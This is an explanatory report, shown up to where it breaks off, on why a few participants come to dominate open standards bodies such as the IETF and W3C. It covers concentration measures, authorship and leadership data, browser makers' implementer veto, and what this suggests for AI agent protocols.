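# Why open technical standards bodies come to be dominated by a few participants, and what this predicts for AI agent protocols

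## What does "open" mean in a standards body, and how is dominance measured?

A technical standard is a written description of how a product must behave so that other makers' products can work with it. Email and web pages both depend on standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which dates from 1986, writes many of the protocols that carry internet traffic. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee founded in 1994, writes standards for the web. Both are open to outsiders, but in bodies of this kind a small group usually writes most of the text and makes most of the decisions. The same happens in large open software projects. The pattern matters again because companies are now writing shared protocols for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Examples include the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links agents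 to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which links agents to one another.

Arguments about the pattern often stall on two words, "open" and "dominate", because people use each of them for several things at once.

### Why anyone follows a standard

*A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) describes a standard as an agreed account of how to do something, for people who want to do it. The IETF does not require anyone to use its standards and does not police those who say they do. The benefit of following a standard is interoperability, meaning that products that implement the same standard work together.

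The IETF does not enforce the standards it publishes, which newcomers often find hard to believe. *There Are No Standards Police* (Nottingham, 2024) takes its title from the stock reply IETF people give to anyone who expects enforcement. For every success like HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages, hundreds of finished standards never caught on.

A standard gets its force from adoption. Someone who puts up a website is free to ignore every W3C document, but visitors use browsers, and browser makers mostly use those documents to record what their browsers do. In practice, this makes following the standards close to compulsory. Nottingham thinks it is useful for standards to be optional because a bad one can fail, which lets the process that produces them stay fairly light. If publication alone made a standard binding, he argues, the stakes would be higher, and businesses and governments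 would fight over the text much harder than they already do. The distinction between optional and binding standards is less clear when governments build on a standard after it is published, as many have with the W3C's work on accessibility for disabled users.

Writing a standard gives a company little dominance if nobody uses it. An implementer, meaning an organisation that builds the product in which a standard takes effect, can decide whether the standard succeeds if its product has enough users, even if it wrote none of the standard.

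### Four kinds of openness

Krechmer (2005), in *Open Standards Requirements*, pointed out that "open" means different things to different groups. People who create standards call one open if the meetings were open and the decisions followed consensus and due process. Implementers care more about whether the standard is free to use and whether it favours a competitor. Users, in Krechmer's account, care little about how the meetings went and want compatible products from more than one seller. Krechmer lists ten requirements, only three of which belong to the creators alone.

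The question of who dominates a standards body concerns openness in how standards are created. A body can be open about who may join, who may read the record, who may propose a change, and who may decide. It can easily be open in some of these ways and not others. For example, it can let anyone join the discussion while a handful of people make the decisions.

The IETF is about as open as a body can be on joining, reading and proposing. It has no membership, its mailing lists are open to anyone and mostly have public archives, and anyone can write an Internet-Draft, the document from which a standard starts. Fewer people control decisions. Each working group, a subgroup chartered to write particular standards, proceeds by rough consensus, meaning a chair judges whether the group has heard and answered the objections, even if some people still disagree. According to the IETF AIPREF working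 group's *An Unofficial Guide to Participating in the IETF*, an Area Director appoints the chair, and the chair appoints the editors. Krechmer, who otherwise treated the IETF as one of the more accessible bodies, wrote that its Area Directors had a "dictatorial level of control" over decisions in their areas.

Organisations pay to join the W3C, which had 335 members in January 2026, according to W3C's *Who we are*. W3C's *Membership Fees* lists annual fees, as of April 2026, of 1,905 US dollars for a small Indian company, 7,900 dollars for a US non-profit and 59,500 euros for a large French company. Outsiders can join a working group as Invited Experts if the chair picks them, and about 12,300 people take part in community groups, where early proposals often take shape. Under the rules in W3C (2023), every group's charter is public, but its proceedings may be open to members only. The W3C's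 staff appoint the chairs, and member organisations review a standard before it becomes final. W3C (2025) has since moved that review to an earlier stage of drafting.

Developers propose changes to Linux, the operating-system kernel, by posting patches to mailing lists. A maintainer, who can accept or refuse changes to one part of the code, may then pick up the patch. Only Linus Torvalds can merge patches into the main version, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*.

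People outside Python's core team can write and review patches, and larger questions go through numbered proposals called PEPs. Under Python's governance document (Python, 2018), a five-member steering council accepts or rejects PEPs and is supposed to deliberate in public whenever possible. The core team elects the council, and a newcomer needs two-thirds of the core team's votes to join the team.

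Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep in sync. Anyone in its community can write an Ethereum Improvement Proposal (EIP), according to the *Introduction to Ethereum governance* on the project's website. The teams that maintain the client software, which runs the network, discuss the proposal on regular calls and decide whether to implement it. The people who run the computers, called nodes, then decide whether to install the updated software.

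Linux, Python and Ethereum are software projects that mainly produce code, but they count as standards bodies for the study of dominance because other software has to follow their decisions. Linux programs have to fit what the kernel does. Alternative Python interpreters have to follow the council's decisions about the language. Ethereum's client programs have to apply identical rules, or the network can split into two incompatible chains.

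### Three meanings of dominance

In August 2012 the leaders of the IETF, the W3C and three related organisations signed a public statement of principles against dominance, reproduced in *Affirmation of the Modern Paradigm for Standards* (Housley, Mills and colleagues, 2013). Its due process principle requires that "No one party dominates or guides standards development", and its balance principle requires that no person, company or interest group exclusively dominate. The statement does not define "dominate" or set a threshold, so a body in which one company writes a third of the documents could claim to comply, and a critic could disagree.

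"Dominate" can mean that a few participants do most of the work, such as writing the text or code or sending most of the messages. It can also mean that a few participants have the authority to decide, because they chair the group, sit on the council or control the repository. These two measures can give very different results. In Linux, Torvalds holds all the formal authority because only he can merge changes into the main version, but he directly chose just 112 of the more than 9,500 patches in release 2.6.38 and relied on maintainers he trusted to choose the rest.

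The last meaning of dominance is that participants steer outcomes toward their employers' interests. People who complain about a big company's influence usually mean this. Such steering becomes capture when a body's decisions systematically serve a dominant participant against the body's own purpose. Python caps the number of council members from any one employer because "the mere appearance of any one company dominating" could erode trust.

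Researchers who study the IETF make a similar distinction. *Report from the IAB Workshop on Analyzing IETF Data (AID) 2021* (ten Oever, Cath and colleagues, 2022) summarises a workshop convened by the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that works alongside the IETF. Many of the workshop papers addressed "industry control", which the report divides into technical contributions, together with the ability to get them standardised, and competition for leadership roles.

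Each meaning of dominance needs its own evidence. Archives and code repositories show who did the work. The list of office-holders and the body's rules together show who has authority. To show that an employer steered the body, one would need to know what the employer wanted and what the body would have decided without the employer's influence, and no archive records the latter. A high share of the work is a reason to look for steering but doesn't establish it, since an engineer who writes half a standard may be writing what everyone else in the group wants.

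### Measures of concentration

Work is the easiest of the three to count, and researchers usually summarise the count as concentration, the degree to which a few people or organisations account for most of it. Let there be *n* contributors, and let $s_i$ be the fraction of all contributions that contributor *i* made, with the largest first. The simplest measure is the top share, the fraction that belongs to the largest *k* contributors:

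$$T_k = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_k$$

It is easy to read, but it depends on the choice of *k* and is blind to how the work divides within the top group. The Herfindahl index, which economists use for markets, takes in everyone by summing the squared shares:

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2$$

Squaring gives large shares extra weight. The index equals 1 if one contributor does everything and falls to 1/*n* if all *n* contribute equally. That second fact gives the index a handy inverse, the effective number of contributors:

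$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{H}$$

It is the number of equal-sized contributors who would produce the same index. The Gini coefficient, which *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) applies to a blockchain network, compares every contributor with every other:

$$G = \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} |s_i - s_j|$$

where both sums run over all *n* contributors. The coefficient is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person among many does everything.

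Suppose a working group has ten contributors, who wrote 40, 20, 10, 10, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 per cent of its text. The top-two share is 60 per cent. The Herfindahl index is

$$0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.0016 + 0.0009 + 0.0004 + 0.0001 = 0.228$$

and the effective number of contributors is 1/0.228, or about 4.4. Ten people took part, but the work is as concentrated as if four or five had shared it equally. The largest contributor alone supplies 70 per cent of the index. The Gini coefficient comes to 0.53.

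Published figures for the same quantity can look very different. Competition authorities square percentages instead of fractions, so 0.228 becomes 2,280 on a scale that ends at 10,000. Under the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, a market above 1,800 points is "highly concentrated", and the invented working group would qualify. That threshold comes from merger policy, which is concerned with market power, so it is a loose guide at best for a group of people editing a document. Studies also use the inverse differently. *Diversity, Productivity, and Growth of Open Source Developer Communities* (2018) sums the squared shares of companies in open-source projects and uses the square root of the inverse as its diversity index, which would turn 4.4 into 2.1.

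The Gini coefficient needs the most care because it measures inequality, which is different from concentration. *The Geography of Open Source Software* (2021) makes this distinction when choosing a measure for where developers live. Two people who split all the work evenly have a Gini coefficient of 0, meaning perfect equality, but a Herfindahl index of 0.5, which is very concentrated. Adding 90 people who subscribed to the invented group's mailing list and never wrote a word raises its Gini coefficient from 0.53 to 0.95 but leaves its Herfindahl index at 0.228. This is a problem for measuring open bodies such as the IETF, which counts more than 7,000 active participants a year, including people who attended only one meeting. A Gini coefficient over all 7,000 measures something different from one over only the people who wrote documents, and a body that welcomes more onlookers will look more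 unequal if they are counted.

### Where the counts go wrong

Contribution counts record what people did, so they show little or nothing of some of the strongest power in a standards body, the power to stop a change by not acting. An Ethereum client team can decline to build a change, and node operators can decline to run it, so developers tend to avoid proposals that they expect to be refused. In Linux, a patch that draws no complaints can still go unmerged because the responsible maintainer is busy with a day job, and the documentation advises contributors to keep resending it.

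Counts also treat trivial and vital contributions alike. *Who is the Real Hero* (2023) compared developers' share of commits, the recorded changes to a code base, with an estimate of what their changes were worth, across 174 open-source Java projects. It identified 2,282 developers whose commit numbers overstated their contribution and who rarely changed what the code did. The estimate depends on a chosen formula, so it does not settle who mattered most. Still, the top developers' share of commits could greatly overstate or understate their share of the contribution.

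Every claim about companies rests on affiliation, the employer or sponsor that a participant declares, which is also the least reliable part of the measurement. At the IETF it is an open text field, and ten Oever and colleagues describe people entering the same employer with different spellings, spacing and capital letters. Mergers and subsidiaries make it even harder to group participants by company. The workshop also discussed "indirect" affiliations, in which money comes from somewhere other than the named employer and researchers would have to trace the funding. The W3C requires participants to disclose paid consulting on relevant matters, but the rule still relies on people to report their own ties.

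The errors can be large. Suppose each of the same ten contributors appears to have a different employer. If the largest contributor spelled their employer's name one way half the time and another way the other half, a careless count by company would give an index of 0.148 and 6.8 effective companies. If instead the two largest contributors had the same undisclosed sponsor, the correct index would be 0.388 and the effective number only 2.6.

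Careful researchers clean the records by hand, and the results can still be informative. Work by Justus Baron and Olia Kanevskaia, cited by ten Oever and colleagues, found that people become significantly more likely to chair a working group when their small organisation becomes part of a large one. Doty (2021), in *Analyzing IETF Data*, pieced affiliations together from email domains, meeting attendance records, GitHub profiles and the author lists of drafts, and judged the approach feasible though the data were "messy and sometimes missing". People also change jobs, as Doty had just done, moving from the University of California, Berkeley, to the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. Doty suggested that such moves are worth studying in themselves, since a company that wants influence over a standard can hire someone who already has it.

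## Who writes the internet's standards at the IETF?

The IETF publishes its mailing lists, its drafts and the names of the people who write them, so its participants are easier to count than those of most standards bodies. A few hundred people send nearly half of the email and write roughly a third or more of the drafts. Six companies employ more than a third of the people who write the finished documents. It is much harder to find out whether those companies get the decisions they want.

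### From draft to RFC

A working group normally has to adopt an Internet-Draft before it can become a standard. If the group's chairs judge that there is rough consensus to adopt the draft, the group reviews and revises it, usually over many versions. The Area Directors then vote on the document, and if they approve it, the RFC Editor publishes it in the numbered series called RFCs. About 3 per cent of drafts skip the working group because an Area Director sponsors them directly.

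Most drafts never become RFCs. Khare, Karan and colleagues, in *The Web We Weave* (2022), examined IETF records for 2000 to 2019, which contain 32,872 drafts by 8,216 authors. Working groups adopted about 20 per cent of the drafts, and about 75 per cent of those became RFCs, so about 15 per cent of all drafts did. Adoption is by far the biggest hurdle, though not every unadopted draft was rejected, because people also post drafts just to share an idea.

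Publishing an RFC also takes longer than it used to. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the median time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days for RFCs published in 2001 to 1,170 days for those published in 2020. RFCs did not get longer over that period, but they went through more versions, and their authors exchanged email with more people. An engineer whose employer pays for standards work can keep that up much more easily than someone who does it in their spare time.

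### The people at the centre of the email

Most of the IETF's daily work happens on its mailing lists. Khare and colleagues collected 2.1 million messages from 2000 to 2019 and matched the addresses to 44,741 people. They then drew a network for each five-year period, in which two people have a link if one of them replied to the other on any list. To find the most influential people, they used betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person sits on the shortest route between two others. For a person *v* it is

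$$C(v) = \sum_{s \neq v \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

where $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest routes between *s* and *t*, $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those routes that pass through *v*, and the sum runs over every pair of other people.

Suppose two working groups have five people each, and everyone exchanges email with everyone else in their own group. An eleventh person exchanges email with all the members of both. Each of the 25 pairs with one person from each group is connected only through the eleventh person, who therefore scores 25. Everyone else scores zero, however many emails they send. So the measure finds people who connect parts of the IETF that would otherwise not talk to each other. That is a plausible sign of influence, but people with high scores don't necessarily get their way.

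The choice of measure somewhat affects who ranks at the top. Khare and colleagues also tried eigenvector centrality, which gives people credit for links to other well-connected people. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.72, which seems moderate, though they call it very strong.

The top 10 per cent of participants by betweenness, a measure of their position in the network, sent 43.75 per cent of all email on average across the periods. Each of them sent only about 0.05 to 0.08 per cent of the total, which implies a group of roughly 550 to 875 people, with no single person dominating the lists. The 10 per cent who sent the most email must account for at least as large a share.

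People who reach the top 10 per cent stay there for at least six or seven years on average, and newcomers need more years of participation to get in than they used to. Khare and colleagues see a possible benefit, since the IETF is keeping experienced people, but also a possible sign that it is becoming more closed to newcomers, and their data are consistent with both.

The network has nonetheless become less fragile. Khare and colleagues removed the most central people and measured how far the network's largest connected part shrank. In 2000–2004, removing about 5 per cent of participants cut that part by more than half. In 2015–2019, it took about 15 per cent to do the same. The proportion of participants with more than 40 contacts also rose, from about 6 per cent in 2005–2009 to about 10 per cent in 2015–2019. The community came to rely on more people to keep it connected, even though the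 top group's share of the email stayed about the same throughout.

### From email to authorship and leadership

People who are central on the mailing lists also write many of the documents. Between 2010 and 2019, the top 10 per cent of the email network wrote 32 to 42 per cent of the drafts each year. But the most central emailers and the leading authors are only partly the same people. Khare and colleagues compared the top 20 per cent of the email network with the top 20 per cent of a co-authorship network. The overlap was 48 per cent in 2000–2004, peaked at 67 per cent in 2005–2009 and had fallen to 56 per cent by 2015–2019. The leading authors who were missing from the top of the email ranking had typically joined more recently, so people can write a good deal without first becoming central on the lists.

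Chairs come much more reliably from the core. In the year before they first took the job, 87.5 per cent of new working group chairs ranked in the top 20 per cent of the email network, and 67.4 per cent ranked in the top 20 per cent of authors. Both rankings rose further in the year after, probably in part because running a group means writing to many people. But the earlier figures show that Area Directors mostly pick chairs who are already prominent. This is a sensible way to find someone who knows the process, but it also gives the authority to judge consensus to people who already do much of the talking.

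More people now hold that authority. *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023) studied the IETF's hierarchy through its email and found that chairs rose from 6 to 10 per cent of active participants. One likely reason is that more groups now have at least two chairs, so that one can step in when another is ill or has a conflict of interest. Area Directors, whom a Nominating Committee selects, stayed below 1 per cent.

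### Which drafts do working groups adopt?

Most drafts are never adopted, so Khare and colleagues tested what predicts adoption. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to 11,632 drafts, 17 per cent of which had been adopted. The inputs described each draft's authors over the five years before they submitted it, including their network position, how much email they had sent and who employed them. Some versions also used the words of the emails that discussed the draft.

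One way to score such a model is by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen adopted draft above a randomly chosen unadopted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

| Information in the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Number of drafts the authors had submitted before | 0.500 |
| Authors' employers | 0.605 |
| Authors' betweenness centrality | 0.655 |
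| Share of authors among the most central 10 and 20 per cent | 0.663 |
| Words of the emails about the draft | 0.681 |
| All of the author information, without the words | 0.692 |
| Everything | 0.744 |

The authors' network position was the most useful information about them for predicting adoption, while the number of drafts they had written before did not help. A company could not have improved its odds simply by posting more drafts. Even with everything included, the model ranked the pair wrongly about a quarter of the time, so it leaves out much of what decides adoption, probably including the merit of the proposal.

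In a separate analysis, Khare and colleagues put the features on a common scale and estimated how strongly each was linked to adoption when the others stayed fixed. The centrality of a draft's most central author had a coefficient of 0.169, so one standard deviation more centrality went with about 18 per cent higher odds of adoption ($e^{0.169} \approx 1.18$). The coefficient was 0.130 for having an author from Cisco, the network equipment maker, and 0.100 for having one from the telephone company AT&T.

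The employer coefficients are harder to interpret because a draft either has a Cisco author or does not, so the standard deviation depends on how many drafts have one. If a fifth did, the standard deviation would be 0.4, and having a Cisco author would be associated with about 38 per cent higher odds of adoption. A draft that otherwise had a 17 per cent chance of adoption would then have about a 22 per cent chance, which is a real advantage, although most such drafts would still fail.

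The benefit did not extend to every large employer. Juniper, another equipment maker, had a smaller positive coefficient, and China Mobile had a negative one. Huawei employed more of the leading authors than any company except Cisco, yet it is not among the employers with a statistically significant link to adoption. If adoption depended on headcount alone, Huawei should have one of the strongest links.

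Khare and colleagues write that a prominent employer "positively impacts" a draft's chances, but a correlation can't establish that. The author information dates from before each draft, so the draft's success can't have produced it. But central participants may write better drafts, or know which problems a group wants to solve. A group may also be more confident that someone will build a protocol if one of its authors works at Cisco. To separate the effect of an author's reputation from that of the work's quality, researchers need drafts whose readers couldn't see all the authors' names. A quirk in how the IETF announced drafts once created something close to that.

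### The companies behind the authors

Weyrauch and Winzen, in *Internet Fragmentation, Political Structuring, and Organizational Concentration in Transnational Engineering Networks* (2021), examined the whole RFC series from 1969, cleaning up company names by hand. In the early years most authors came from American universities and a few research firms. Companies, now the main source of authors, arrived in numbers between about 1989 and 1995, when the web appeared and the US government opened the network to commercial traffic. The six companies that have supplied the most authors since 1990 accounted for about a quarter of RFC authors at the start of that period and over 35 per cent in 2018.

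McQuistin and colleagues found a similar rise using a list of ten leading employers, whose share of RFC authors grew from 25.6 per cent in 2001 to 35.4 per cent in 2020. Cisco alone employed about 12 per cent of authors in 2020. Khare and colleagues found that the most prominent authors were also concentrated in a few organisations. Of the 915 people in the top 20 per cent of the co-authorship network in 2015–2019, 342 worked for ten organisations, including about 253 at Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson or Juniper.

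Weyrauch and Winzen chose their six companies by total authorship over the whole period, and McQuistin and colleagues seem to have chosen their ten in much the same way. Because the number of RFC authors grew over time, this method favours firms that were large late in the period, such as Huawei, over firms that were large early and then declined. Some of the measured increase therefore comes from how the companies were chosen. Counting the ten largest companies in each year would avoid the problem.

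The author pool as a whole is also far from concentrated by the standards that competition authorities use. If no employer has more than 12 per cent of the authors, the Herfindahl index cannot exceed 0.12, or 1,200 points, well below the 1,800-point mark for a highly concentrated market. The true figure for 2020 must be much lower, because only Cisco was that large. But decisions happen in working groups, and the body-wide figures cannot rule out that one company supplies half the active members of a group while supplying very few of all IETF authors.

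Leadership positions are also concentrated in a few companies. Weyrauch and Winzen found that most of the 242 working group chairs in spring 2019 came from a few major organisations, with Cisco and Huawei prominent among them. About 60 per cent of the chairs, and 10 of the 15 Area Directors, worked for American organisations.

The large companies don't necessarily act as a bloc. Competitors often write documents together. Khare and colleagues counted 772 drafts with authors from more than one organisation in 2000–2004 and 3,083 in 2015–2019. Huawei appeared to keep co-writing with other companies at the same rate after the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2019.

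Weyrauch and Winzen also tested for national blocs by checking whether authors from the same country, or from countries with similar political systems, were more likely to work together. They found weak effects that mostly disappeared when they excluded American authors. They did not examine whether the leading companies got their way on particular standards.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

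Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues (2025) extended the count to 2023 in *Two decades of IETF affiliations*, using data on 73,764 people and 6,940 organisations. They found that the diversity of organisations grew at first and then levelled off, and may have declined by some measures, including meeting attendance and RFC authorship. In the accompanying talk, they said that the number of organisations taking part was stable but that fewer were writing drafts and RFCs. They also said that the number of individuals had fallen and that concentration across organisations was "(very) roughly stable".

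Put side by side, the results look contradictory:

| Source | What it measures | Period | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khare and colleagues | Dependence of the email network on its most central people | 2000–2019 | Falling |
| Khare and colleagues | Share of email from the top 10 per cent | 2000–2019 | Stable |
| McQuistin and colleagues | Share of RFC authors at ten leading employers | 2001–2020 | 25.6 to 35.4 per cent |
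| Weyrauch and Winzen | Share of RFC authors at six leading companies | 1990s–2018 | About 25 to over 35 per cent |
| Zhang and colleagues | Inequality of participation across organisations | 2001–2023 | Roughly stable |

Much of the conflict goes away when people and companies are counted separately. Suppose a company has two engineers who each write 20 of a body's 100 documents. Ten years later, it has ten engineers who each write 5 of 100. The company's share has risen from 40 to 50 per cent, while its busiest engineer's share has fallen from 20 to 5 per cent. Something like this could easily have happened at the IETF as companies like Huawei built up large standards teams.

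The rest of the difference comes mostly from what each study counts. About 85 per cent of drafts never become RFCs, and large employers can afford to keep people involved until the end of the process. Zhang and colleagues also count people who attend meetings and send email, which brings in many organisations that never publish anything. For RFC authorship alone, they agree that diversity stopped growing and may have shrunk. However, their data record an employer for only 30,096 of the 73,764 people, or 40.8 per cent. The safest reading is that large companies gained a bigger share of RFC authorship in the 2000s and 2010s. There isn't good evidence that the rise has continued since 2020.

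The companies at the top also changed. According to McQuistin and colleagues, Huawei began to rise in 2005 and reached 9.7 per cent of RFC authors in 2018, before slipping to 7.1 per cent in 2020. Google first appeared in 2006 and had 3.8 per cent by 2020. Nokia fell from a peak of 3.6 per cent to 1.7, and Microsoft from 3.3 per cent to 0.7. Around 30 per cent of the authors in a typical recent year had never written an RFC before. Cisco kept its place. McQuistin and colleagues have it as the largest employer of RFC authors in every year from 2001 to 2020, although Weyrauch and Winzen put Huawei first in 2018. Differences in how the two studies merged company names and counted repeat authors could explain the disagreement.

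People move between these companies, so researchers can study whether the employer makes a difference. Zhang and colleagues identified 3,658 people who changed affiliation, about 12 per cent of those with a recorded employer. A person's output and engagement in the IETF rose for a short time after a move. Moves were also associated with a higher chance that an RFC was published, but with slower publication. These results fit Doty's idea that a company can gain influence by hiring someone who has it. They equally fit the simpler explanation that companies hire people to do IETF work and give them time for it.

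### The IETF in 2025 and 2026

The IETF counted 8,590 participants in 2025, of whom 4,457 posted to its mailing lists and 3,112 wrote drafts. They submitted 3,274 drafts, and the IETF published 208 RFCs, down from 309 in 2020. Most of the RFCs published in 2025 began as drafts years earlier, so dividing 208 by 3,274 doesn't give the share of drafts that become RFCs.

Meeting attendance has been growing. The March 2025 meeting in Bangkok drew about 1,300 people and the March 2026 meeting in Shenzhen about 1,500, according to IETF figures that include online participants. In July 2026, 1,224 people attended in Vienna and another 555 took part online, according to the meeting's proceedings (IETF, 2026). About 1,900 had registered, and turnout had not been that high since December 2000. It was the first meeting for 22 per cent of those who registered, according to IETF plenary slides. Three of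 the five sessions on possible new work listed by the IETF concerned AI agents. It will take years to learn how many of the newcomers join the core.

It is harder to tell which companies they write for. In 2026 the IETF's *Statistics* page described its authorship figures as "not currently available". The most recent official breakdown by employer is a copy of the IETF's *Internet-Draft and RFC statistics* from April 2024, which lists some companies under several names. Cisco Systems is the largest single entry, with 161 authors, while "Huawei" has 94 and "Huawei Technologies" has 98. The entries with Huawei in their names total 208. Including its American research arm, Futurewei, as McQuistin and colleagues do, brings the total to 242, about a tenth of all the authors listed. The Cisco entries total 170. A few people may be counted twice, but combining the entries still puts Huawei ahead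 of Cisco.

Many participants doubt that their colleagues act independently of their employers, but they mostly trust the way working groups reach decisions. In the community survey that the IETF (2026) published in July, 63.65 per cent of respondents were corporate employees. Respondents rated a series of statements about working groups, and for the fourth year in a row they gave the lowest score to the statement that people contribute as individuals and not as representatives of their employer. It scored 3.39, compared with 4.10 for the statement that groups make choices based on rough consensus. Fewer than 4 per cent of the roughly 50,000 people invited responded, and the sample may lean towards those who care most about the IETF.

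Employers also pay for much of the leadership. According to the IETF's (2026) transcript of the July plenary, IETF chair Roman Danyliw thanked the organisations that support the Area Directors. He said the directors' work was possible largely because of their employers, though not every director has an employer paying for it.

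## How much say do browser makers have over web standards?

At the IETF, a large employer can supply many of the authors and still fail to get its way. Browser makers have a stronger hold on web standards because websites can only use what browsers support. They have an implementer veto: if the makers of the main browsers decline to build a feature, it has no effect, even if every other W3C member wants it.

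### How a document becomes a W3C standard

The W3C calls its finished standards Recommendations. A working group publishes a Working Draft, revises it, and then publishes a Candidate Recommendation, a version it considers ready for people to build and test. Under *Process 2025* (Daoust, 2025), the group chooses when to advance a document, the W3C's staff approve the move, and the Advisory Committee reviews the document before it becomes a Recommendation. Every member organisation has one representative on that committee, so Google has the same formal weight there as a small non-profit. The staff can't approve a document while a formal objection to it is unresolved.

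The group also has to show that people can build what it has written. Under the 2023 process document, W3C staff ask whether anyone has implemented each feature and whether independent implementations work together. They also ask whether people other than the authors built any of them, and whether the public can use them. The staff may waive this requirement for a compelling reason, which they must explain to the members. According to W3C, the 2025 revision kept the same qualifications. The process requires two products from two different implementers only when a group wants a fast-track update, although participants often describe two independent implementations as a flat rule.

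For example, WebTransport, which lets web pages exchange data with a server with little delay, had to remain a Candidate Recommendation until at least 30 October 2026 while implementers demonstrated that their versions worked together, according to the CADE Project's *W3C advances WebTransport browser API towards recommendation*.

### Who takes part

Browser makers send more people to the W3C than anyone else. Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025), in *Who shapes Web standards?*, used the W3C's public data from July 2024 to count each organisation's representatives in 195 groups. The chartered groups, which include all the working groups, admit only members, staff and invited experts. The rest, mostly community groups, are open to anyone.

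In the chartered groups, 20 of 397 organisations supplied half the representatives. The Gini coefficient was 0.68, compared with 0.44 in the open groups. To check whether chance could explain the gap, Xavier and colleagues repeatedly drew 397 organisations from the open-group data. Only 1.1 per cent of these samples were as unequal as the chartered groups. They suspect the membership fee selects for large organisations and those keenest to influence standards.

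Google had 693 representatives, three times as many as Microsoft, which had the second most. Apart from the invited experts, the four largest groups all came from major browser makers. Google's representatives made up 7.8 per cent of all participants, but that total includes thousands of people from outside the membership. Xavier and colleagues also report that American members had 2,245 representatives, or 65.7 per cent of those from all members, which implies that members had about 3,400 representatives in total. If they counted Google's representatives in the same way, Google supplied about a fifth of that total.

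Each organisation has one vote, however many people it sends. But a large contingent can make support for a proposal look broader, and it lets a company argue the same position in many groups at once. The data cover only who joined a group, so some of the 693 may never have spoken.

The concentration also varies by subject. Xavier and colleagues used a method that normally finds themes in documents from the words that occur together, treating each organisation as a document and each group it joined as a word. Across the 38 largest groups they found five themes, and 91 per cent of organisations placed more than half of their people in one. The browser makers were concentrated in the theme covering core web technology, advertising and privacy. Payments, accessibility, and digital credentials with internet-connected devices drew different organisations. Xavier and colleagues describe the W3C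 as a "patchwork of independent projects", which leaves smaller organisations room in areas that the browser makers mostly ignore.

Editors write the text of a standard, so counting them is a closer measure of who does the work. Gamalielsson and Lundell (2017), in *On organisational involvement and collaboration in W3C standards through editorship*, recorded the editors of all 265 Recommendations published by the end of July 2016. The editors came from 234 organisations, and 82 per cent of the standards had editors from more than one organisation. Of the 15 organisations that had edited the most standards, 12 were companies with more than 250 employees. Companies with 10 to 250 employees helped edit 55 standards, and those with fewer than ten helped edit 52.

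This looks fairly open, but the count gives the same weight to standards that browsers never use. One of these, OWL, a language for describing knowledge so that software can reason about it, had the most editing organisations. Large companies were the only editors for 12 of the 89 technologies, including web performance and DOM events, both of which depend on browsers. Gamalielsson and Lundell sorted organisations by size and type, so their results can't show how much of the editing browser makers did.

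### The implementer veto, step by step

For a feature of web pages, a working implementation means one in a browser engine, the part of a browser that reads a page's code and draws the page. Engines are enormous, and only three are in wide use. Google leads the development of Blink, which Chrome and Microsoft's Edge use. Apple makes WebKit for Safari, and Mozilla makes Gecko for Firefox. Igalia (2026), an open-source software company that tracks new web features, reports how many of the three engines support each one.

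Suppose that 332 of the W3C's 335 members want a new feature, but Apple, Google and Mozilla refuse to build it. The working group can still write the specification, and the members can still support it in review, but the group will have no browser implementations to show. Even if the staff waived the requirement for implementations, the feature would not work for anyone visiting a website that used it. Developers would have no reason to use it, so the Recommendation would have no effect.

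A refusal by one company is less decisive. Two other engines can still supply two independent implementations, so in principle no single engine maker can block a standard. In practice, the effect of a refusal depends on how many people use the engine. Blink handles most of the world's browsing, so few developers will rely on a feature it lacks. A refusal by Mozilla matters much less because far fewer people use Firefox.

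Browser makers can also build a feature before any standard exists. MIT's *Lecture 23 Web Standards* gives the example of colour gradients in CSS, the language that controls how pages look. Internet Explorer and Safari each shipped its own way of writing them. The standard that followed used a different, simpler form, so shipping first didn't decide the final text, but it did put gradients on the agenda. An organisation without a browser would find that much harder to do.

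### Bargaining power inside the W3C

Lauber's MIT master's thesis, *Investigating Motivational Drivers of Participation in W3C's Web Standards Development Process* (2025), analyses the W3C using game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Lauber interviewed 13 people and compared what different players stood to gain. Browser makers and long-standing members had more power than web developers and newcomers to get the specifications they preferred.

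Browser makers have an advantage because they can refuse to build a feature. If talks fail, they still have a browser that works with existing websites, while a developer who wanted the feature gets nothing, so browser makers can hold out longer. Long-standing members have an advantage because they know how to use the process. Lauber told a W3C meeting in November 2025 that newcomers without the right background find it hard to take part, according to the minutes (W3C, 2025). Lauber's interviewees thought that people could abuse the rules for a while, but that others would eventually stop working with them.

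Thirteen interviews, all in English, are a small basis for ranking power, and they record participants' beliefs about influence. Lauber, who works at Microsoft, acknowledged the small sample. Some people at the meeting also thought the analysis gave browsers too much prominence. One mentioned digital publishing as W3C work that isn't for browser makers. A participant from Sony said that financial companies implement the W3C's payment standards. In those areas, other companies can hold the implementer veto.

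Most paying members seem to think they get some influence. In W3C's *2025 World Wide Web Consortium Membership Survey*, 135 of 156 responses listed influence and participation as a benefit of membership, and average satisfaction was 4 out of 5. Organisations that had given up on the W3C and left would not have answered.

### How the W3C lost control of HTML

Browser makers can also develop standards outside the W3C, as they did with HTML, the language used to write web pages. The W3C published HTML 4.01 in 1999 and then turned to XHTML, a stricter language in which a single syntax error could stop a page from displaying. The W3C planned XHTML 2 as the next version, which would not be compatible with existing pages.

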